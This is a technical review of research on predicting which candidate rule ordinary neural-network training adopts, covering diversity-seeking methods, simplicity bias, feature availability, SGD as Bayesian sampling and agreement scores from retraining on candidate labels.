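A diverse list of candidates can leave out what ordinary training learns. With two classes, there are 2^N ways to label N new inputs, or about 10^30 for 100 images. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data and produce any of these labelings. A diversity penalty pushes the candidates to differ from one another, but it contains no information about which labeling ordinary training would produce.

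Benoit and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that for N new inputs and any target labeling, there are 2N − 1 candidates such that any two agree on at most half the inputs and none agrees with the target on more than half. A list with almost twice as many candidates as inputs can therefore meet the diversity requirement without including any candidate that does better than chance.

The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of strings of 0s and 1s chosen so that any two differ in many places. For N = 4, the code consists of the eight four-digit strings with an even number of 1s, and any two differ in at least two places. Each string can stand for one candidate's answers on four new images.

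Now suppose the target gives the answers 0111. Flipping the last three digits of every string in the code turns 0000 into 0111, so the code now includes the target. The flip doesn't change whether two strings agree in any given place, so the distances between strings stay the same.

| Original string | After flipping the last three digits | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0111 (the target) | 4 of 4 |
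| 0011 | 0100 | 2 of 4 |
| 0101 | 0010 | 2 of 4 |
| 0110 | 0001 | 2 of 4 |
| 1001 | 1110 | 2 of 4 |
| 1010 | 1101 | 2 of 4 |
| 1100 | 1011 | 2 of 4 |
| 1111 | 1000 | 0 of 4 |

Removing the target leaves seven candidates, which is 2N − 1. A code for eight inputs can be built by making two longer strings from each original string. One is the string written twice, and the other is the string followed by its complement (every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 to 0). This gives 16 strings of length eight, any two of which differ in at least four places. Repeating the step gives codes for 16 inputs, 32 inputs and so on. Benoit and colleagues state the proposition without restricting N, but it fails for some values. With three inputs, at most four labelings can differ pairwise in two or more places, and the proposition would need six. This hardly matters for the argument, since the construction works whenever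 the dataset's size is a power of two.

Benoit and colleagues use the intended rule as the target, but the flipping step works for any string, so the target can also be the answers of an ordinarily trained model. The proposition then implies that seven mutually diverse candidates can all miss the adopted hypothesis on four inputs, and that 2,047 can all miss it on 1,024. A D-BAT list includes one ordinary run, so it can't miss that run, but the target could be a run with a different seed.

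The proposition covers the worst case. It shows that such a list exists but doesn't establish how often a search would produce one. Real networks don't choose labelings at random, and Benoit and colleagues found that networks retrained on the answers of D-BAT and DivDis models agreed with each other much more than networks retrained on random answers. The searches therefore find rules that networks can learn consistently. Ordinary training also favours such rules, so the list is more likely to include the adopted rule than the proposition alone would suggest. But there can be many learnable rules, and a short list could contain several of them without the adopted one.

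### What published accuracies imply about coverage

Neither Teney and colleagues nor Benoit and colleagues report how often diverse candidates agree with separately trained ordinary networks. Their accuracy figures still narrow the possible range, because two models' error rates limit how often they can agree or disagree.

The collage experiment of Teney and colleagues is the best evidence for coverage. On a test set where only the handwritten digit predicted the label, the 160 ordinary networks, which all relied on the digit, were 99.7% accurate. In sets of eight networks trained with the gradient penalty, the best network on this test set averaged 97.3%. The task has two classes, so the two kinds of network can disagree only where one of them is wrong. That is at most 0.3% + 2.7% = 3.0% of the images, so they agree on at least 97%. With 64 diverse networks, the best accuracy was 95.5%,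 and the same calculation gives at least 95.2% agreement.

The diverse sets clearly included the rule that standard training adopted. The candidates give different answers on most of these test images. The experimenters randomized the other three pictures, so at least one conflicts with the digit in seven images out of eight. Even if all the disagreements fell on those images, agreement on them would still be at least 94%. By comparison, the network that read house numbers best in the sets of 32 was right on 51% of the digit test images, so it matched the ordinary networks about half the time.

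This was an easy test, however, because the experimenters had planted four cues in separate parts of the image and every ordinary network learned the same one. The result doesn't show whether a search would find a rule that combines cues, or one that ordinary networks learn with only a few random seeds.

High coverage can also come from a search that fails to diversify. Teney and colleagues first tried training their networks one after another, but each new network tended to use a different pixel of the same digit instead of using another picture. Such a list may stay close to what ordinary training learns, but it leaves out the alternatives. A list of ordinary runs would have the same strength and weakness.

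Benoit and colleagues' figures for DivDis suggest the opposite. They trained models on product photographs and clip art from Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of everyday object, and tested them on ordinary photographs. For each combination of architecture and pretraining, they report the accuracy of an ordinary model and of the better of two DivDis heads. If the ordinary model is right on 55.5% of the photographs and neither head is right on more than 10.3%, each head must disagree with the ordinary model on at least 45.2% of them. The table applies this calculation to four of the ten combinations.

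| Network and pretraining | Ordinary model | Better DivDis head | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 55.5% | 10.3% | 45.2% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (masked images) | 61.2% | 47.9% | 13.3% |
| Vision transformer, labelled images | 75.9% | 70.7% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 58.3% | 55.9% | 2.4% |

With DINO pretraining, neither head can be what the ordinary model learned. In seven of the ten combinations, the better head was less accurate than the ordinary model, although the gap was often small. The last column gives only a lower limit on how often the two disagree, because models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different photographs and, with 65 classes, can also give different wrong answers to the same one. A small gap is therefore not evidence that they match.

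The diversity penalty may not have caused the misses, because DivDis and the ordinary models had different training settings, and the DINO network may simply have trained badly under DivDis. Even so, a forecaster who used that list of candidates would have missed the adopted hypothesis. The experiment suggests a simple check: where some labels are available, compare each candidate's accuracy with that of an ordinary run. A large gap rules out a match, so there is no need to compare individual answers.

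### Longer lists, judged by the intended rule

Benoit and colleagues also tested whether more candidates help. They trained lists of two to five candidates on Office-Home and on Waterbirds-CC, a dataset of bird photographs in which species and background always match during training. For each method and dataset, they used the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining to see whether a longer list could match the best combination. An oracle picked the most accurate candidate from each list. The Waterbirds-CC figures are for the worst-classified group of images, and all figures are averages over three seeds.

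| Dataset and method | 2 candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, best so far | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, newest model | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, best head | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, best so far | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, newest model | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
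| Office-Home, DivDis, best head | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The best D-BAT figure can't fall as candidates are added, because each new model leaves the earlier ones unchanged. DivDis retrains all its heads for each number of candidates, so its best head can get worse. Neither method improved appreciably with extra candidates. Changing the network mattered much more. With two candidates, the best combination reached 67.7% for D-BAT and 70.5% for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, and 79.2% and 70.7% respectively on Office-Home.

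Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, and the accuracy of the best head fell as the number grew. Their preliminary explanation is that with more than about eight heads, training no longer minimizes the diversity penalty well. The penalty is an average over all pairs, and 64 heads make 2,016 pairs, so two nearly identical heads add very little to it. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead. On the collages, however, larger sets of networks did better at recognizing the clothing and the picture of a car or truck. That experiment used the gradient penalty and planted cues, so more candidates may help only with some methods and tasks.

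All these figures measure whether the list contains the intended rule, and they can stay the same whether or not it contains the adopted one. In the D-BAT row for Waterbirds-CC, the ordinary model at the start of the list reached 33.1% and the second model reached 57.1%. The oracle therefore never picked the ordinary model, and deleting it would leave every number in the row unchanged, even though a forecaster would lose the one candidate known to come from standard training. The same is true on Office-Home, where the ordinary model reached 61.2%.

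Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on Waterbirds-CC and used a few labelled test images to choose the better one. It reached 36.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. By this measure, the pair is a poor list of candidates because it doesn't contain the intended rule, but it shows directly what two standard training runs learned. DivDis's high score means that one of its heads was close to the intended rule. A separate test would be needed to show whether the other head matched what ordinary training learned.

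## Simplicity as a predictor of the adopted candidate

When a list of candidate hypotheses includes the one that training adopts, a forecaster still has to pick it out. The obvious guess is the simplest candidate, because neural networks tend to fit data with simple functions even when more complex ones fit equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias can support a forecast only if someone can measure how simple each candidate is before seeing which one training adopts.

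### Four equally reliable cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tests which cue a network uses when several are equally reliable. Each image shows a single object on a black background. In the training set, the object's colour, shape, scale and orientation each determine which of three classes it belongs to, while its position varies at random. For example, class 1 might consist of small red squares, class 2 of medium green ellipses and class 3 of large blue triangles, with a different orientation for each class. A network can then classify every training image correctly using any one of the four cues.

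The test images cover all 81 combinations of the four cues, only three of which appeared in training. A small blue ellipse, for example, belongs to class 1 by scale, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour. The researchers scored each network once per cue, counting the class given by that cue as correct. A network that always classifies by colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because any other cue agrees with colour in a third of the combinations.

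The researchers trained three kinds of network, each from 10 random starts: a plain feedforward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The feedforward network and the Vision Transformer scored 33.3% for every other cue, so they relied almost entirely on colour. ResNet20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order, so it sometimes departed from colour when the cues conflicted. When they stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the dominant cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

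A forecast of "colour" would have been right for all three architectures. But ten similar results per architecture don't rule out rare exceptions. Even if 26% of runs adopted another cue, there would be about a 5% chance that all ten runs used colour.

The results were less clear for photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted one of two labels. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single cue explained their perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used an unlabelled cue. The networks could also have combined the three cues. A majority vote, for example, would be right on every face where the cues agree and would match each cue on 75% of faces if every combination were equally common. Either way, a list of three single-cue rules would not have included the adopted hypothesis.

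### Estimating how complex a cue is

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by the complexity of each cue. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and define a cue's complexity as that of the simplest function that reproduces its labels with almost no error. No algorithm can compute this exactly, so as a substitute they trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels and counted the parameters of the smallest version that got fewer than 1% of the training labels wrong.

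| Cue | Parameters needed | Order of preference | Order by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

(The last column belongs to a separate measurement, described below.)

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly. Four cues have 24 possible orders, so a measure unrelated to preference would match by chance about 4% of the time. But colour was the only cue that won when all four were available, and a random guess would pick it one time in four. The rest of the order comes from ResNet20's departures from colour and from runs on altered training data.

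The estimates are also coarse. Successive estimates among the first three differ by a factor of about 3.8, roughly what doubling the number of channels would produce. If the researchers tested only such doublings, two cues that needed 5,000 and 17,000 parameters would have received the same estimate.

Their paper reports the preferences first and then offers complexity as the explanation, and it gives no complexity estimates for the face cues. Nothing suggests that they adjusted the measure to fit, but they were explaining a result they already had. A forecast would require estimating the complexity of new cues before anyone trained a model on them together.

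### Why simple rules could be more common

The proposed explanation concerns parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings produce the same function, and simple functions seem to have more of them. In a toy network with 20 weights that can each be on or off, a rule that fixes 5 weights leaves 15 free, so 2^15 settings produce it. A rule that fixes 12 weights has only 2^8 settings, so a random choice of weights would produce the first rule 128 times as often.

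For real networks, Scimeca and colleagues rely on an earlier result about the probability p(f) that random weights produce a function f:

$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a > 0 and b are constants that don't depend on f. The formula gives an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be rare. The argument also assumes that training reaches each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to that function's share of parameter space.

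To examine parameter space directly, the researchers first needed networks that followed the less popular cues. They obtained these by training on all combinations of cues, with labels that followed one cue. They then measured flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises when the weights change. For a network with weights x, loss f and a small step of length ε in a random direction r, their estimate is

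$$\kappa\approx\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon r)]-f(x)\big),$$

averaged over 100 directions. The loss rose fastest around orientation solutions and more slowly around the others. On the faces, however, it rose faster around gender solutions than around age solutions, although networks preferred gender to age. Ranking those cues by flatness would have put gender last.

They estimated abundance in two ways. The first was the size of a solution's basin of attraction, the region from which training leads back to the same cue. They added random changes to the weights of a network that followed one cue, retrained it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how large a change made it switch cues. Colour again ranked first and orientation last, but shape and scale swapped places. For the second estimate, they connected two solutions by a curve along which every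 network fits the training data. Between the colour and orientation solutions, networks along most of the curve followed colour.

These distances are weak evidence of actual volumes. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 21,000, and ResNet20 has far more than 1,000 parameters. A small error in a measured radius could therefore reverse a ranking by volume.

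### What an ordinary run learns first

Complexity can also mean the time a network takes to learn a cue. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used this definition in an earlier experiment with two cues. One was a scatter of pixels, spread evenly or gathered in the centre or the corners. The other was a combination of three small symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. Networks needed about 95 epochs to learn the scatter alone and about 849 to learn the symbols alone. When both cues were present and reliable, the networks learned only the scatter.

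The researchers then gave 23% of the training images a scatter from the wrong class. The table shows average test accuracy over five runs for networks with one hidden layer. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Training data | Hidden neurons | Images with scatter only | Images with symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues reliable | 100 | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Scatter wrong in 23% | 10 | 81.2% | 73.3% |
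| Scatter wrong in 23% | 100 | 77.4% | 85.0% |
| Scatter wrong in 23% | 500 | 78.5% | 86.5% |

Learning speed predicted the outcome when both cues were reliable. With the less reliable scatter, the networks used both cues, and the larger networks did better on the cue that takes nine times as long to learn. The learning times came from separate runs, each on a single cue, so a forecaster could measure them in advance. Wolnitza and Dellen used them only as a possible explanation of their results.

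Other work finds a similar order within a single run. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) describes research in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training, before the network learned more complex functions. A review in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers typically learn effects of a few inputs before effects that depend on many inputs together.

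An early cue can also hold back later ones. With cross-entropy loss, the update from a training example is proportional to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. With two classes, this probability starts at about 0.5. Once colour alone makes the network 99% confident in the right answer, it falls to 0.01, so the example contributes 50 times less to learning shape. The usual name for this effect is gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem behind it proves only that strengthening one feature weakens the trained network's response to another, and doesn't show the gradients shrinking during training.

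Researchers disagree about how complete the suppression is. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, as Benoit and colleagues later did. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, even when the photograph changed greatly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest components of networks trained on this task and concludes that the networks do learn features of the photographs. If the predictions still follow the digit, the adopted hypothesis is still the digit rule, but the network may also contain information about the photograph.

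Early learning is also an incomplete guide to the final choice because a network's behaviour can change later in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a network's behaviour early in training to estimate how readily it will learn a cue. On bird photographs with two unintended cues, the estimate identified the one that the network learned faster than the intended cue, but it could not detect the other, which the network learned later. In the grammar task of Qin and colleagues, some runs kept switching between rules throughout training, so their early behaviour could not have been enough to predict the outcome either.

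### When ease of extraction outweighs reliability

Two rules can be equally simple and still differ in how easily a network finds them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers created inputs that were lists of 100 numbers, with two hidden features each encoded along its own random direction. To make one feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger constant.

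The intended feature was right 90% of the time. When the other feature was equally reliable, networks relied more on whichever had the larger scale. With a big enough difference in scale, they did so even when the larger feature was less reliable. Using a second, less reliable feature can be sensible, but networks relied on the larger feature more than the statistically best classifier did. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

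A theoretical analysis in the same paper gives the point at which the preference should change. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of its class averages from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A more reliable feature has a larger μ. In a simplified network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs), the shortcut has more influence than the intended feature when

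$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}}>a_{\text{intended}}\,\mu_{\text{intended}}.$$

If the intended feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, their μ values are 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut needs a scale only 1.24 times as large as the intended feature's. If the shortcut is right 60% of the time, it needs a scale about 5.1 times as large. The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

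The networks' strong and consistent preference for one cue over the other is a problem for complexity as a predictor. Each rule checks whether a single combination of the inputs is positive, so programs for the two rules are about equally long. A measure like the size of the smallest network that can learn each cue should therefore give a tie.

Here Hermann and colleagues set availability before training, so they could not have fitted it to the outcome. They also made the shortcut more available in images by drawing it as a larger object, and the network again favoured it even when it was less reliable. For photographs of birds, they saw that networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified, and inferred that the background was more available. Because they based this inference on the networks' reliance, it alone could not have predicted that reliance. They then tested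 the inference by removing parts of the background or its colour, and the networks became better at classifying the photographs by the bird.

Availability also depends on what the network has learned before. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work showing that when two image features are equally reliable, a network typically favours the one that a linear classifier could read out more easily before training. This is useful to a forecaster, who can measure it without finishing a training run. Pretraining changes how easily features can be read out, since a pretrained network already extracts some of them well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that a network without pretraining made less use of the intended feature on the bird photographs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, allow for this by defining a rule's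 description length relative to a particular learner, whose prior knowledge can shorten the description, so the same cue can be more complex for one model than for another.

### Whether training selects rules by volume

The parameter-space explanation assumes that training finds functions roughly as often as random weights would produce them. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on small batches of data. For each function that fits the training data, they compared the probability that SGD ends at that function with the probability of getting it by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only networks that fit the data. The second probability is a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of random networks as the prior.

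In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They identified each function by the network's answers on 100 test images. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is impractical, so they sampled a million functions from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network.

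The two distributions were very similar. Of about 10^30 possible functions, a few tens accounted for 90% of the probability in both, and the probabilities of individual functions usually agreed within a factor of ten. In 97.7% of the SGD runs, the network learned one of the 913 functions that appeared in both samples. The agreement held broadly for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. In a separate calculation, functions with a higher Bayesian probability also tended to be simpler, meaning that small changes to the input changed their outputs less often.

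In this experiment, the researchers sampled the Bayesian distribution independently of the trained networks, so it could have served as a real forecast. In tests with cross-entropy loss, they collected functions from trained networks and then calculated their Bayesian probabilities. This method can't show whether sampling would have found those functions.

A factor of ten is still too wide for a calibrated forecast. If the calculation gives a hypothesis 5%, ordinary training might adopt it in anything from 0.5% to 50% of runs. A larger limitation is that the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the common functions differed mainly in which few digits they got wrong. The experiment didn't include inputs on which two rules, such as one based on colour and one based on shape, conflict. An experimenter could use the same method with such inputs in place of the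 100 test images, and the result would then estimate the distribution a forecaster wants.

There are reasons to expect SGD to differ somewhat from Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the equation for SGD closely resembles one whose solutions are samples from a Bayesian posterior. The two would match only if the random variation in the gradients were equal in all directions and constant during training. Mingard and colleagues also found small differences that depend on the optimizer and batch size. When they used the neural tangent kernel, another model of very wide networks, its samples missed functions found in about a third of the SGD runs. The theory of availability described above uses the same kernel.

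### The architecture's preferred complexity

If random weights already favour simple functions, the bias might come from the network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of functions produced by untrained networks with random weights in three ways: how rapidly the output varies, what order of polynomial describes it and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed. ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, deeper networks and larger weights produced much more complex functions.

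A network's preferred complexity affects which cue it adopts in training. In one experiment, researchers placed a band of colour beside handwritten digits, so that each predicted the target, a number between 0 and 1. They then changed the network's preferred complexity by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks relied on colour, the simpler cue, when the constant was small. Their accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones. The training data were the same throughout, so "the simplest candidate wins" holds only for some architectures.

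They measured the complexity of the untrained networks without using the outcome. But they identified the best match between network and digit from the accuracy of the trained networks, and they describe the match as a hypothesis. They also found that some activation functions failed on complex tasks even at the right overall complexity, so a single measure of complexity doesn't capture everything an architecture favours.

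These results also qualify an argument that the optimizer hardly matters. Lai and Jin report that networks trained without gradients did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. Teney and colleagues reply that this depends on the architecture, because they could not reproduce the effect with a network designed to have no preference for simple functions. In a successor paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned activation functions for particular tasks. The best ones for image classification were nearly identical to ReLU and its close relatives, but several other tasks needed a bias towards more complex functions. Most systems use standard components, so a preference for simplicity remains a reasonable starting assumption for image classifiers. The evidence for language models is more limited. In *Neural Redshift*, an untrained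 GPT-2 (an early language model) produced fairly repetitive text, but that doesn't show which of two rules a trained model would adopt.

### Ranking a list of candidates by simplicity

A diversity search produces trained networks, which may not correspond to cues that a person can name. A forecaster could still estimate their complexity by labelling a set of inputs with each candidate's answers and finding the smallest network that learns those labels. (The agreement score uses the same labels to measure how consistently networks generalize from them.)

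The choice of simplicity measure can change the ranking, however. In Lee and colleagues' task with three interchangeable inputs, a rule that uses one input has a shorter description than the equal mix that ordinary models learned, so ranking by description length would have put the wrong candidate first. Counting the equal mix as simplest, as Lee and colleagues do in the two-input version, would have given the right forecast. Forecasters therefore have to choose the measure in advance, because they could otherwise call whichever candidate training adopted the simplest.

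None of these studies measured the complexity of an agent's goal. "Go right" seems simpler than "get the coin", but people who judge this usually already know what the CoinRun agents did. A fair test would measure complexity before anyone looks at a standard run, by training policies of different sizes on each goal, in levels where the goals conflict, and recording the smallest policy that succeeds. It would also have to include "go to the wall", which is hard to rank against "go right" by intuition.

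## Predicting the winner by retraining networks on each candidate's labels

A candidate can also supply the labels for new training runs. If networks trained on its labels all generalize in the same way, the candidate suits the architecture and optimizer, and ordinary training may be more likely to adopt it. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov and colleagues, 2022) measures how consistently networks generalize with an agreement score, which is how often two networks trained on the same labels from different random initializations give the same answer on unseen inputs.

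To score a candidate h, an experimenter uses it to label a set of training inputs, which gives a dataset D_h. The experimenter then trains two networks on D_h with different seeds and counts their matching answers on a set T of unseen inputs. If A is the training procedure and s₁ and s₂ are the seeds, the score is

$$\mathrm{AS}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[A(D_h,s_1)(x)=A(D_h,s_2)(x)\big]\right].$$

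Suppose there are two classes and, for every unseen input, 90% of runs give the same answer. Two runs then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², so the score is 0.82.

The formula compares the networks with each other, not with h, so they can score high without having learned h. Atanov and colleagues prove that with a score of 0.82, the networks match their own majority answer on 82% to 91% of the unseen inputs. But h could give those inputs the opposite labels, and the networks' accuracy on h could then be as low as 9%. A high score is therefore necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient.

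They first tested the score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They made 20 human labelings by splitting the ten classes into two groups of five, and 20 random labelings by assigning each image a 0 or 1 at random. With 45,000 training images, the networks fitted every labeling perfectly. Human labelings scored about 0.85 on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, while random labelings scored close to 0.5. The gap also appeared with other architectures and when the two runs differed only in data order. With very small training sets, the random labelings' scores rose and the gap shrank, possibly because the networks barely moved from their starting weights.

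### Searching for labelings with high scores

Atanov and colleagues then searched for other labelings with high scores. One network labels every image, and two more networks train on those labels. The search measures how well the two trained networks agree, then traces back through both training runs to compute how a small change to the labeling network would affect their agreement. It adjusts the labeling network to raise the agreement and repeats the process.

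Full training runs would take far too much compute, so the two networks train for only 50 steps. A second term in the objective keeps the labelings different from one another. In one run on CIFAR-10, which took about a day, the search produced 32 labelings that scored about as high as the human ones. On average, two of these labelings matched on 51% of the images. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because the two classes are swapped whenever that improves the match. Some of the labelings seemed to follow colour, with blue sky or water in one class and orange images in the other.

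Many high-scoring rules mean nothing to a person. One labels each image by whether the pixel at a fixed position is greener than a threshold. This rule scored about 0.98, and networks trained on it reached 96% test accuracy. Even ranking the images by the output of a network with random weights and splitting them into two equal classes gives labels that score about 0.85.

Task discovery resembles diversity-seeking training, but it starts from unlabeled images, whereas D-BAT and DivDis look for rules that fit a given set of training labels. A discovered labeling becomes a candidate only if someone selects images on which it matches the labels a network will train on.

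### Training data that fit two labelings

Atanov and colleagues made such selections, which they call adversarial splits. They took a human labeling and a discovered one, then put every image where the two agree into the training set and every image where they conflict into the test set. Both labelings therefore fit the training data perfectly, and every test image is a separating input. The images and their human labels stay the same.

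A network trained on a random half of the images gets about 80% of the human test labels right. On an adversarial split, accuracy falls to about 20%, according to the summary of the result by Benoit and colleagues. There are only two classes, and the human and discovered labels always conflict, so these networks must match the discovered labels on the other 80% of images, which means they mostly adopted the discovered rule.

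Atanov and colleagues tested whether the score predicts which labeling a network follows. They took 10 discovered labelings and 4 human ones, built a split for every pair, and trained a network on each split. Accuracy on the first labeling in a pair rose with its score minus the other's. When the scores differed enough, the network followed the higher-scoring labeling.

This is more direct evidence than the studies of simplicity provide, because it compares many pairs of rules using a score measured in separate training runs. Fourteen labelings give 91 pairs, whereas Scimeca and colleagues had one set of four cues on their synthetic images. The scores came from random splits of the images, so Atanov and colleagues did not adjust them to fit the outcome. The networks under test were trained in the standard way, with no diversity penalty, and the test images showed which rule each had adopted.

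The result has limits as a forecast. Each labeling appears in 13 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and all come from one collection of small images. Atanov and colleagues report a correlation, not the probability that the higher-scoring rule wins. They also say the cause still needs a theoretical explanation. One possible explanation is that the score partly measures learning speed, since 50 training steps are enough to separate random labelings from the rest. The green-pixel rule would be a useful test. It outscores the human labelings, so the score predicts that a network would choose it over a division into animals and vehicles.

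When two labelings had similar scores, the networks followed neither, and their accuracy on both was close to 50%. In most of these cases, networks with different seeds agreed with one another, so they had converged on a third rule rather than each learning something different. A forecaster considering only these two candidates would have missed it, even though both candidates fitted the training data and scored well. A small gap between the top scores may therefore be a sign that the list of candidates is incomplete.

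Adversarial splits also lowered accuracy on other tasks. For ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and CelebA (photographs of faces), Atanov and colleagues used labelings from untrained networks instead of running the search.

| Task | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA, blond hair or not | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 29% |

These results are less informative about which rule the networks adopted. With more than two classes, the second labeling predicts only which group of classes an image belongs to. On CelebA, 42% accuracy means the networks matched the untrained network's labeling on 58% of the test images, a much weaker preference than on the two-class CIFAR-10 splits.

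### Why the training labels cannot rank the candidates

A candidate affects its agreement score only through the labels it gives to the training inputs. If two candidates agree on all of those labels, they produce the same dataset D_h and get the same score. With the cows and camels, for example, the animal rule and the background rule label every training photograph identically, so retraining on those labels can't distinguish between them. The candidates from a successful diversity search all agree on the training inputs in this way, so they all get the same score.

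Atanov and colleagues could rank their labelings because they had labels for the whole image collection. They measured the scores on random splits, where two labelings typically differ on about half the training images. A forecaster would likewise have to use each candidate to label more inputs. For example, the forecaster would add photographs of cows on sand, labeled "camel" for the background rule and "cow" for the animal rule.

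Retraining on a candidate's labels changes the training problem, because the networks now see separating inputs whose labels favour one rule. The score therefore measures how consistently networks learn a rule when the data require it, while the forecast is about which rule they learn when the data don't require a particular one. The results on the adversarial splits suggest that the two are related, but the definition of the score doesn't guarantee this.

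The choice of further inputs can also affect the ranking. If a forecaster adds very few, the candidates' datasets remain almost identical, and so do their scores. The test inputs matter too. When Atanov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on other images, such as textures, satellite photographs and house numbers, the scores of discovered labelings stayed almost constant for two of the three architectures, while those of human labelings varied more.

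The scores also have to come from the same architecture as the run being predicted, because a rule that one network learns consistently may suit another poorly. Across the human labelings, scores on ResNet-18 and on an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network) correlated at 0.8. When Atanov and colleagues included the labelings discovered with ResNet-18, the correlation dropped to 0.17.

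The compute required is another obstacle. Scoring five candidates takes at least ten full training runs, and a forecaster could instead do ten standard runs and see directly what ordinary training adopts. The 50-step version used in the search processes at most 25,600 images per network, compared with 4.5 million in a full run, and its ranking of labelings had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from full runs. A forecaster would still need to check that the 50-step version predicts adoption as well as the full one does.

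### Scores of diversified models

Benoit and colleagues used further inputs in this way to score the models that D-BAT and DivDis find. Each diversified model labelled the unlabelled images. The researchers trained two new networks on these images together with the original training data, then compared the two networks' answers on held-out images. For CIFAR-10, they built the training data so that a discovered labelling always matched the human one. The Waterbirds column is for networks without pretraining.

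| Source of the labels | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, MLP | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.63 | not reported | not reported | 0.55 |

The random labelings keep the true labels on the original training data and are random only on other data. This probably explains why they score 0.63 rather than 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

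The diversified models score far above the random labels, so they follow learnable rules and not the arbitrary labelings that Proposition 2 allows. But a high score doesn't show that a standard training run would adopt the rule. In the first column, the human labeling has the highest score, yet Benoit and colleagues chose a high-scoring discovered labeling as its competitor to create data on which ordinary training goes wrong. If training behaves as it did on the adversarial splits, a standard run would adopt the discovered rule instead of a human rule that scores 0.83. The comparison also lacks scores for the discovered rule and for an ordinary model trained on the same data, which would be the two most useful scores for a forecast.

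On ResNet, the scores for D-BAT, DivDis and the human labeling are also too close to rank. They differ by at most 0.02, about as much as scores vary between seeds. On the adversarial splits, scores this close often meant that the network followed neither rule.

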